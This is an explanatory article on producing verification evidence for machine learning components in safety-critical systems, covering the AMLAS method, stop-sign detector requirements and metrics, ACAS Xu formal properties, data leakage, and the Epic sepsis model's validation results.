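# Verification Evidence for Machine Learning Models in Safety-Critical Systems

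## What the verification stage receives and what it must deliver

Verifying a machine learning model means checking, after training and before release, that it meets its safety requirements on inputs not used in its development. This matters most where a wrong output can hurt someone, as when a car misses a stop sign or a screening tool overlooks a tumour. The models discussed here learn from examples that people have labelled. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. The developers hope that the model will also be right about examples nobody has labelled, an ability called generalisation.

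Engineers have for decades verified safety-critical software against a detailed specification. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the usual chain, in which requirements for the aircraft lead to requirements for each system and then for each item of equipment. At every step, the designer can explain how the lower requirement serves the higher one. With a trained model, "those links are broken". The most detailed description of what the model does is the model itself, which may be a neural network with thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace those weights back to a requirement. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union's aviation safety agency similarly argued that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it (EASA, 2026).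 Verifiers therefore have to examine how the model behaves and know a good deal about where its data came from.

### Where verification sits in the lifecycle

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed methods for producing such evidence and arranged them along a lifecycle of four stages. In the first, data management, engineers collect samples, clean and label them, look for gaps, and add artificial samples where real ones would be too expensive or dangerous to get. In model learning, they choose a type of model and a loss function (the measure of error that training tries to minimise), set the parameters of the training algorithm, and train the model. In model verification, they look for evidence that the trained model generalises, and return to an earlier stage if verification fails. In deployment, they combine the verified model with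 conventional hardware and software, monitor it and update it.

Calinescu and Paterson later worked with colleagues at the University of York on Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building a safety case for a machine learning (ML) component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, and the journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), keeps them. Because AMLAS started from the 2019 survey, most of its stages correspond to those in the survey.

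| AMLAS stage | What the team does | Counterpart in the 2019 lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the ML component | None: the lifecycle takes requirements as given |
| 2. Safety requirements assurance | Restates them as measurable demands on the model | Partly "requirement encoding", an activity within verification |
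| 3. Data management | Specifies, produces and checks the data sets | Data management |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and selects one | Model learning |
| 5. Model verification | Checks the selected model independently | Model verification |
| 6. Model deployment | Integrates the model, tests it in place and plans the monitoring | Model deployment |

AMLAS adds the two opening stages, which change what a verification result can mean. An accuracy of 97% doesn't show whether a model is safe until someone has worked out which errors lead to which hazards in a particular system. Assurance work goes on alongside development, and a finding at any stage can reopen another, so stages may repeat or happen in a different order.

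AMLAS mainly addresses models trained offline on labelled data. The FAA would class these as "learned AI", because they stay fixed in operation, rather than "learning AI", which keeps changing in use. Paterson and colleagues had components such as image classifiers in mind, not large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and reward. Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, to emergency braking for pedestrians and to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues describe these studies as "some evidence of applicability", which seems right, because the studies indicate that teams can follow the method but do not establish how much safer the resulting systems are.

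### Requirements and the operating domain

An ML safety requirement is a measurable demand on the model's performance or robustness, derived from a safety requirement on the whole system. Robustness is the model's ability to keep meeting a requirement when something such as fog or sensor noise disturbs its inputs. AMLAS calls for both performance and robustness requirements.

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a car that must obey stop signs. Their safety analysis sets three targets for the object detector. When a stop sign stands within 80 metres on the planned path, the detector must detect it correctly in 95% of video frames. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These targets describe performance on the road, but a verifier needs a measure that can be calculated from labelled images,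 so Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, between 0 and 1, combines how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how closely its boxes fit the signs. For robustness, the detector must reach the same 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The team must separately determine whether a score of 0.90 is enough to meet the three original targets, and justify its answer.

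The listed conditions describe part of the operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish this domain from the far larger set of inputs that the model could accept. A model that takes grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, accepts 256^65,536 different images, almost all of them meaningless speckle. The operating domain contains only the small fraction that a camera might deliver in the intended setting. Ashmore and colleagues also treat separately the inputs an attacker might craft and those caused by faults elsewhere in the system. A cracked lens, for example, belongs to the failure domain, whereas a fly on the lens belongs to the operating domain. These boundaries matter because a verification result supports a claim only about the conditions it covers. They are hard to draw, and Paterson and colleagues say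 that how to assure the completeness of an operating domain description is a subject of ongoing research.

### Three data sets

AMLAS requires three separate data sets. The developers use the development data to train and tune the model. They hold the internal test data back from training and use it to compare candidate models. They have no access to the verification data, which is used to test the model only after they have judged the model fit for release.

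Internal test data cannot double as verification data, even though the model did not train on it, because developers use it repeatedly to choose and adjust models. If a team trains forty candidates and keeps the one with the best internal score, part of the winner's lead is luck with those particular samples, and every further round of adjusting and retesting fits the choice a little more closely to them. Hawkins and colleagues also argue for keeping verification data hidden from developers, because a developer who knows which sample caused a failure can find a model that handles that sample and still fails on others of its kind. Unlike the developers, the people who gather verification data are looking for realistic ways to make the model fail.

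In AMLAS, the development data includes what practitioners commonly call "training data" and "validation data". The term "validation data" can be confusing, because this data helps to tune the model and does not provide an independent check on it.

### What goes in and what comes out

Stage 5 of AMLAS, model verification, receives the ML safety requirements, the verification data and the one model the developers selected. It must deliver verification results, a verification log and a verification argument.

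Every ML safety requirement must have at least one verification activity. Teams can use testing, formal verification or both. In testing, verifiers run the model on verification data and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the model has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. The results record whether each requirement was met or violated, or whether the check was inconclusive. If it was inconclusive, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the team may need more verification data.

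The rule stops a team from using a good overall score to hide a requirement it never examined. But the rule is easy to satisfy, since a single run on ten foggy photographs would meet it for a requirement about fog. The team therefore has to argue in the log that the activity was adequate.

For testing, the log records the range of tests, why the team ran each one, and the bounds and parameters it chose. For formal verification, it lists the techniques and records how people translated requirements from ordinary language into formal ones. It also documents how the team kept the verification data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues want independence in proportion to how critical the model is. Drawing the development and verification data from different hospitals may be enough for a less critical model, while a more critical one may need separate engineers, or a separate organisation,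 to verify it.

The verification argument links each result to the requirement it supports and includes the assumptions and uncertainties involved. It then becomes part of the safety case. Most of its readers did not help build the model. Ashmore and colleagues define the stage's output with these readers in mind, requiring it to include enough information for a potential user to decide whether the model suits the intended application.

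### Internal testing, validation and monitoring

Verification and internal testing support different decisions, though both may run the same model against the same requirements and report the same metrics. Developers test internally to choose among candidate models and improve them, and they may repeat the tests as often as they like. Verifiers take the chosen model as it stands and report whether it meets its requirements.

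"Validation" is harder to define because machine learning and software engineering use the word differently. Ashmore and colleagues note that in machine learning it means the development team's frequent evaluation of a model during training to calibrate the training algorithm. In software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets the needs of its intended users. In draft guidance on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration acknowledged that the AI community uses "validation" for data curation and model tuning, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The agency itself uses the word to mean confirmation that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

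In engineering, verification means checking whether the model meets the requirements as written, and validation means checking whether a system built to them does what its users need. A detector could pass every check on fixed stop signs and still leave a car unsafe at roadworks if nobody wrote a requirement for hand-held signs. Stage 2 of AMLAS is meant to catch such omissions early. Domain experts review the ML safety requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them to see what happens.

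A verified model must also work on its final hardware. In the stop-sign example, the developers use the TensorFlow library, but the car's computer requires the lighter TensorFlow Lite, which stores the weights at lower precision. The deployed model therefore differs slightly from the one the verifiers checked. Paterson and colleagues have the team repeat verification activities on the deployment hardware as part of integration testing.

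Once the system is in use, online monitoring compares the component's performance with its safety requirements so that the wider system can switch to a fallback. The monitor may also be a learned model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes one that must pass verification by independent testers before it goes into service.

 The 2025 paper also keeps the monitor's verification data out of its training, as AMLAS does for the component itself.

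Offline monitoring checks for changes in the setting that make the requirements unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues cite a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed that the system could correctly classify a sample as positive yet mark too little of the tissue on its map, a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed. Verification against the original requirements was unlikely to expose this hazard, because the requirements were based on that analysis.

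### What makes the evidence usable

Ashmore and colleagues ask that verification evidence be comprehensive, contextually relevant and comprehensible.

Comprehensive evidence covers all the requirements and operating conditions for the intended use. It also covers the qualities that earlier stages should have ensured, such as the completeness of the training data. In the stop-sign example, the team finds that its data contains too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. If the team had tested without them and reported an overall score of 0.93, the score would have been accurate, but a safety engineer could have learned almost nothing from it about performance in heavy rain, which the robustness requirement explicitly includes.

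Evidence is contextually relevant when people can relate it to something that matters in the system's real setting. Hawkins and colleagues give the counterexample of a proof that a network keeps its answer for one particular image as long as the pixel values change by less than 0.06. The proof is valid, but an engineer cannot convert 0.06 into an amount of rain, so it does little to show whether the network works in rain.

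A comprehensible result must make its limits and assumptions clear, and must report a failure with enough information for someone to fix the cause. A counterexample, a specific input for which the model violates a requirement, shows the violation but doesn't explain it if developers receive only a grid of pixel values. Ashmore and colleagues contrast this with a method that tabulates failures by features such as car model, surroundings and brightness. An analyst might conclude from such a table that the model misses white cars driving away on forest roads, and the developers would then know which pictures to collect.

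Ashmore and colleagues sorted the methods available in 2019 by these properties and found that most helped to make evidence comprehensive. Far fewer helped to make it relevant or comprehensible, and formal methods were especially weak in both respects. Part of the difficulty starts earlier, with the requirements. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

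## Turning safety requirements into tests and provable properties

Verifiers can check a requirement only after someone has turned it into a quantity to measure or a statement to prove, and each rewording can change its meaning. These changes are easy to follow for the stop-sign detector because two published accounts trace its requirements from the vehicle to the test. Paterson and colleagues use the detector to explain AMLAS. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles to the same detector.

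### From missed signs to missed frames

In both accounts, safety analysts start with the vehicle and decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so the car can miss the sign in some frames and still stop. The designers use the frame rate and the car's rule for deciding that a sign is present to work out how many frames the detector must get right. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away detection must begin.

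This analysis leads to the first target, detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The 1% limit on false signs is meant to prevent needless stops, which could cause rear-end collisions. The 1.2-metre limit on position error is meant to keep a car on a motorway from braking for a sign that applies only to the exit. Neither account gives the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot check that the 95% target follows from it.

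The first target can also be read in two ways. Suppose a car passes twenty signs, each visible for the same number of frames, and the detector finds nineteen of them in every frame and the twentieth in none. It has detected signs in 95% of frames, but the car has driven straight through a junction. The detector passes if the 95% applies to all frames pooled and fails if it applies to each sign separately.

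The 1% limit on false signs is Paterson and colleagues' wording. In Hawkins's version, where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably meant that the detector must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, though, the sentence could permit a detector that reports a false sign in 98 out of 100 such frames, an ambiguity that a second reader might have caught. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) ask teams to show that ML safety requirements keep the intent of the system requirements, cover them completely and are unambiguous.

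### What mean average precision measures

To score a detector, verifiers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real signs. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes match. It is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Verifiers can then calculate two proportions:

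- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all real signs

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the car acts only on boxes above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off lets the car find more of the real signs but usually produces more false detections too. Plotting precision against recall for every possible cut-off produces a curve, and average precision is the area under it. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of these areas over all types of object. Some benchmarks also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If stop signs are the only type, the mean over types is the same as the average precision for stop signs.

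In both accounts, MLR1 requires an mAP of 0.90, and MLR2 requires the detector to maintain it across the listed conditions. Neither account states an IoU threshold, so two laboratories could test the same detector on the same images and disagree about whether it passes. MLR2 also gives the levels of rain and fog only as "low", "med" and "high", so someone still has to define how much rain or fog each level means.

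### How a detector can pass and still miss too many signs

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 images, each containing one stop sign. It finds 920 of the signs, makes no false detections, and misses the other 80 at every cut-off. Its precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.92, where the curve ends, so its average precision is 0.92 and it satisfies MLR1. But it has missed the sign in 8% of frames, and the safety analysis allowed only 5%. Since precision cannot exceed 1, the area under the curve cannot exceed the highest recall. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the detector can find at least 90% of the signs at some cut-off, so it could miss 10%, twice the permitted rate. The car may do worse, because it uses a single cut-off. If engineers set that cut-off high to reduce false detections, the car might find only 800 of the 1,000 signs while the average precision remained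 0.92.

Precision depends on the share of detections that are false, but the safety target limits false signs per frame. A detector with 950 correct detections and 50 false ones has a precision of 95%. If the false ones came from 1,000 frames with no sign, the rate is 5% per frame, five times the limit. If they came from 10,000 such frames, the rate is 0.5% and the detector meets its target.

Position is harder to recover from the score, since IoU compares areas in an image and the target is in metres. Suppose the car judges distance from the size of the box alone, and the detector draws a box inside the true one, with the same shape and an IoU of 0.8. Each side is about 11% too short, so the sign seems about 12% further away than it is. At 10 metres the error is just under 1.2 metres, which meets the target, but at 80 metres the same IoU gives an error of more than 9 metres. *Logically Sound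 Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) similarly concludes that, under stated assumptions about the software that plans the car's movements, IoU has no direct correlation with safety.

To justify the 0.90 threshold, a team has to show that any detector that breaks one of the three safety targets will also fail the test. Paterson et al. and Hawkins propose the reverse check, which would calculate distances from the images to show that an IoU poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre target. This could show that the threshold is not needlessly strict, but not that it is strict enough. Hawkins does warn that using a composite measure requires understanding how its parts combine. It would be simpler to report misses, false signs per frame and position errors separately, at the cut-off the car will use.

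*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) sets measurable requirements for the detector in a simulated system that brakes for pedestrians. The detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Within 80 metres, it must make no more than 0.1% false detections per image and locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, it must also not miss any pedestrian in more than one image. This last requirement is stricter than the 7% limit, because a detector that missed a pedestrian in 7% of images independently would comply in about 96% of runs, and one whose misses always filled a whole run would comply in 93%.

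A plain miss rate gives the same weight to missing a pedestrian in front of the car as to missing one far off to the side. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a version of recall that gives more weight to dangerous objects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a marked region of interest. Both measures reflect the hazard more closely, but the team must then justify its choice of weights or region.

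### From single frames to the vehicle

One missed frame rarely causes a crash, so the vehicle's risk depends on how misses cluster. Let p be the probability that the detector misses a sign in one frame. The probability of missing five given frames in a row is p⁵ if misses are independent, but p if they are fully correlated, so that a detector which misses the first frame also misses the rest.

| Misses per frame (p) | Five in a row, independent | Five in a row, fully correlated |
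|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

At the 5% miss rate that the stop-sign target allows, the probabilities of five misses in a row under the two assumptions differ by a factor of 160,000. Real detectors fall somewhere between them, and a little correlation is enough to make five misses in a row far more likely than independence implies. If 1% of signs are so faded that the detector always misses them, and it misses the others independently about 4% of the time, the overall miss rate is still 5%. But the probability of five misses in a row is about 1 in 100, nearly all of it from the faded signs. A verifier who records only the overall rate cannot tell this detector from one with independent errors.

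*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) examines how missed detections in individual frames could lead to a crash when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The car's detector processes ten laser-scan frames a second. A tracker keeps each detected vehicle on record until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues calculated that five further misses could interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames.

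On recorded city driving, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. Assuming independent misses, they calculated that the probability of 14 or more misses in one approach was at most about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. Crowded scenes accounted for almost 90% of the combined risk, even though their measured miss rate was slightly lower, because 67 frames were too few to rule out a much higher rate.

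The combined limit is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assumed one such approach every 500 metres, which gives as much as one crash every 5,000 kilometres. They deliberately made the estimate pessimistic by treating every approach with 14 misses as a crash, but assuming that misses are independent makes it more optimistic. With fully correlated misses, the limit for ordinary scenes would be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times higher. Salay and colleagues accept that independence fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. Correlation depends on the cause of the error, since rain may disturb frames separately, whereas a car's troublesome reflective surface is present throughout the approach.

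Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also indicate that the timing of missed detections matters. When one car followed another, the share of runs without a collision stopped rising once the detection rate for the leading car reached about 75%. Even at a low detection rate, the following car could avoid a collision if the time between detections was short enough.

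Engineers can also derive a target for the detector from a target for the vehicle. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that a severe perception error would coincide with a potentially dangerous traffic situation 19.9% of the time, which allows about five severe errors for every vehicle failure that the target permits. The percentage depends on the mix of speeds and traffic, so a team could not simply reuse it for a car on different roads.

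### Writing a requirement as a provable property

Formal verification checks a property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the set. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the property holds when f(x) is in Y for every x in X. A single exception makes the property false, so a target such as "95% of frames" has no direct equivalent.

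Much of the research on proving such properties uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers trained 45 neural networks to replace a lookup table that was too large for certified aircraft hardware. Each network receives five numbers about the system's own aircraft and another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance between them in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's nose, in radians
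- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The network scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is selected. Four are weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the fifth, "clear of conflict", means that no turn is needed.

Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

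> For every input with 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960:
> score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Katz and colleagues proved this property for 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the other three, which handle cases where the aircraft will stay a safe vertical distance apart for at least a minute.

ACAS Xu suits this treatment because its inputs are physical quantities. Camera images are grids of pixel values, and nobody has a formula in pixels for "contains a stop sign". For images, engineers usually start from a labelled picture and describe the changes that should not affect the model's output, such as every level of artificial haze up to a limit. The proof then covers those pictures under the modelled haze, and someone must argue separately that real fog looks similar.

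### What a correct proof can leave out

The formal statement of the third property covers much less than its wording does. Relative heading ψ runs from −π to π radians, and an intruder flying exactly head-on has a heading of either −π or π. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 therefore covers intruders up to about 2.4 degrees off head-on in one direction only. An intruder one degree off in the other direction has a heading of about −3.12, so the proof does not cover it. The output condition is also loose, since any turn satisfies it, including one in the wrong direction.

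The distance range matters more. At the stated speeds the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. Aircraft at the same height have a near mid-air collision if they pass within 500 feet of each other. The property is sensible, but proving it gives no assurance that the network will order a turn early enough to help.

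A collision also depends on a series of decisions, and the property concerns only one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters and found some that ended in near mid-air collisions, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −π to π. These angles represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

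Engineers can also write a property that is too strict. Katz and colleagues' second property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They found violations in 35 networks and later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well be right, but a team that relaxes a property after it fails needs to record the original wording, the failing inputs and the reason for the change, so that a reviewer can tell whether the team corrected a mistake or lowered its standard.

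### Recording why the translation is adequate

AMLAS calls for a written justification at both steps of the translation. The first explains how the team turned real-world needs into ML safety requirements, including how distances on the road correspond to regions of an image. The second explains why the formal properties adequately represent the intent of those requirements in the operating environment. For the stop-sign detector, a useful record would state the IoU threshold, the confidence cut-off, whether the 95% applies to each sign, and what the team assumed about consecutive misses. For the ACAS Xu property, it would explain the choice of 1,500 to 1,800 feet.

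Reviewers who did not write the requirements can find omissions. In a formal inspection of Borg and colleagues' specification, reviewers found that two robustness requirements were missing, one for recognising pedestrians of any size and one for recognising them whatever their appearance. Inspection is less likely to reveal that a number is wrong. Borg and colleagues took their 93% accuracy threshold from an AMLAS example, so they also tested whether it suited their own system, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests.

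In aviation, EASA expects developers to trace the operating conditions of an ML component to those of the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) points out that the agency doesn't specify tools or processes for doing this. The paper proposes tables that define the conditions at both levels and tries them on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. A reviewer could use such a table to check whether the ranges in a property cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

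## Building verification data that the developers have not seen

Verification data has to represent the inputs that the model will meet after release. It can do this only if nothing about it influenced the model, whether through training or through the developers' choices. Preventing that influence is harder than storing the files separately.

### How far apart the two sides should be

At a minimum, the development data and the verification data must not share any photographs or patient records, because a model can score well on records it has memorised. Even then, both sets of photographs may still come from the same camera, city and season. A detector that depends on some quirk of that camera will pass on both sets and fail with another camera. The team may catch this by using verification data from a different source.

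People who did not develop the model are less likely to share its developers' assumptions when they create verification data. An engineer who designed a detector to cope with rain is likely to think of rain when collecting difficult pictures, and may miss other conditions that the design does not handle. In Hawkins's account of the stop-sign detector, people who took no part in development create the verification set. A separate organisation also has less to lose if the model fails.

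None of these separations makes up for the lack of another. An outside laboratory that tests the detector on pictures supplied by the developers still lacks independent data. Independence should increase with the model's criticality, but Hawkins and colleagues don't specify by how much, so each team has to defend its chosen level in the safety case.

### How development data leaks into a test

Data leakage gives a model information during development that it would not normally have in use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that leakage usually makes the model look better than it is.

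Leakage is easy with video because consecutive frames are almost identical. At 50 kilometres an hour, a camera taking ten pictures a second moves less than a metre and a half between them. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) warns that if a team shuffles the frames before dividing them, one frame may go into the training set and the next into the test set. In the stop-sign example, the team sets aside 20% of the images of each class for internal testing. Suppose the camera photographed each sign ten times and the team picked the test images individually at random. For any test image, the chance that the development data contained no other picture of the same sign would be about 1 in 2 million. The test would show little more than that the detector recognises signs it has already seen. Engineers interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026)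 stressed keeping each recorded sequence together on one side of the split.

That precaution fails if different drives use the same streets. In NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how much this overlap helps the models. They divided the benchmark's four cities into separate regions for training and testing, then trained one version of each model on the original split and another on the new one. They tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither had trained on these scenes, but the version from the original split had often trained on other scenes from the same places. The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point driving score when trained on the new split. A fourth model, which has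 no sensors and so cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

The gap occurred mostly at places where a training drive had passed. For the model with the largest loss, it was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere, and the share of scenes in which that model scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Versions trained on the original split also mapped roads that no camera could see, so they must have memorized them. Löwens and colleagues had earlier found no drop when they removed one city from the training data, but they used partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes and found a drop of about 11 points in that city for two models. They did not determine whether memorization also helps on re-rendered scenes.

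The operating domain determines whether an overlap in location invalidates a test. If a shuttle will only ever drive along the streets in its training data, the team can reasonably test it there, although they should also find out what happens when the streets change. The stop-sign detector has to work at junctions that are not in its training data, so it should be tested at such junctions.

Software can search for near-duplicates by computing a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. This should catch consecutive frames, but it could easily miss the same street filmed from the opposite end, an overlap that location records would reveal. One participant in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* had encountered such images and called them "semantically the same, but not in image space".

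In medicine, the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. A scan consists of many slices, so a team that assigns slices at random will test the model on patients it has trained on, and neighbouring slices look alike. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* cites a finding that slice-level splitting inflated results by 40–55% on smaller data sets and 20–45% on larger ones. Teams can avoid this by keeping all of a patient's scans, from every hospital visit, in the same set.

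Leakage can also happen while the team prepares the data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for predicting cardiovascular disease from records that often lack a blood pressure reading. The team estimates the missing values from each patient's age, using a line fitted to the training set. If it had fitted the line to all the patients, readings from the verification patients would have influenced the model's inputs. The effect would probably be slight, because the team would be fitting a single line to thousands of patients. Leakage would be more serious if the team used all the patients to decide which variables best predict the disease, because it would then be using the correct answers for the verification patients to design the model. The team should fit the line and choose the variables using only development data, then apply both unchanged to the verification data.

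Finally, developers can learn about the verification data from verification results. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of machine learning competitions, where the organisers withhold the test set but repeated scoring still reveals something about it. According to research it cites, this may not lead people to choose the wrong model, but it can make the measured performance unreliable. Developers need to know enough about a failure to correct it, but once they have seen the failing images, those images are no longer independent evidence about the corrected model. One solution is to describe the kind of failure, such as half-hidden signs in fog, and let the developers collect their own examples.

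### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform worse than expected even when its developers divided the data correctly. In 2018 the US software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

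Researchers often judge such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

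In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as an input. A model that raises its score because a doctor has ordered antibiotics may look accurate but gives the doctor little new information. Testing the model on more patients from the same three health systems would probably not have exposed the problem, because Epic would have labelled them in the same way. Verification data therefore has to be independent of the developer in its labels as well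 as its patients.

Later tests of the first version gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average of 0.65. Results varied so much between sites that this average does not reliably predict performance at any one hospital.

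Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's. This time the results largely supported the developer's figures. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. The second version also performed better than the first at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study does not show how it performs without that step. Wong and colleagues advise each health system to test the model locally. As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still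 used the first.

### Why verification data should be harder than ordinary driving

Developers usually want balanced data, so that the model has enough examples of each class to learn from. For the sign detector, the team merged rare warnings about wildlife into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs. Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, and don't ask for it to be balanced or complete. Ordinary driving supplies few of these cases. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a car using its high beam in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This situation is within the operating domain but is unlikely to appear in the development data.

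The stop-sign verifiers add images at the extremes of each listed condition. On the advice of domain experts, they also add combinations that are hard for human drivers or that earlier autonomous systems have handled poorly, such as fog and low light with part of the sign hidden. Both practices come from conventional software testing, where engineers test boundary values and use their experience to guess where errors will occur. The cases must still be realistic. An image of a sign that is 95% hidden would be of little use, because the listed conditions only cover signs that are up to 50% hidden.

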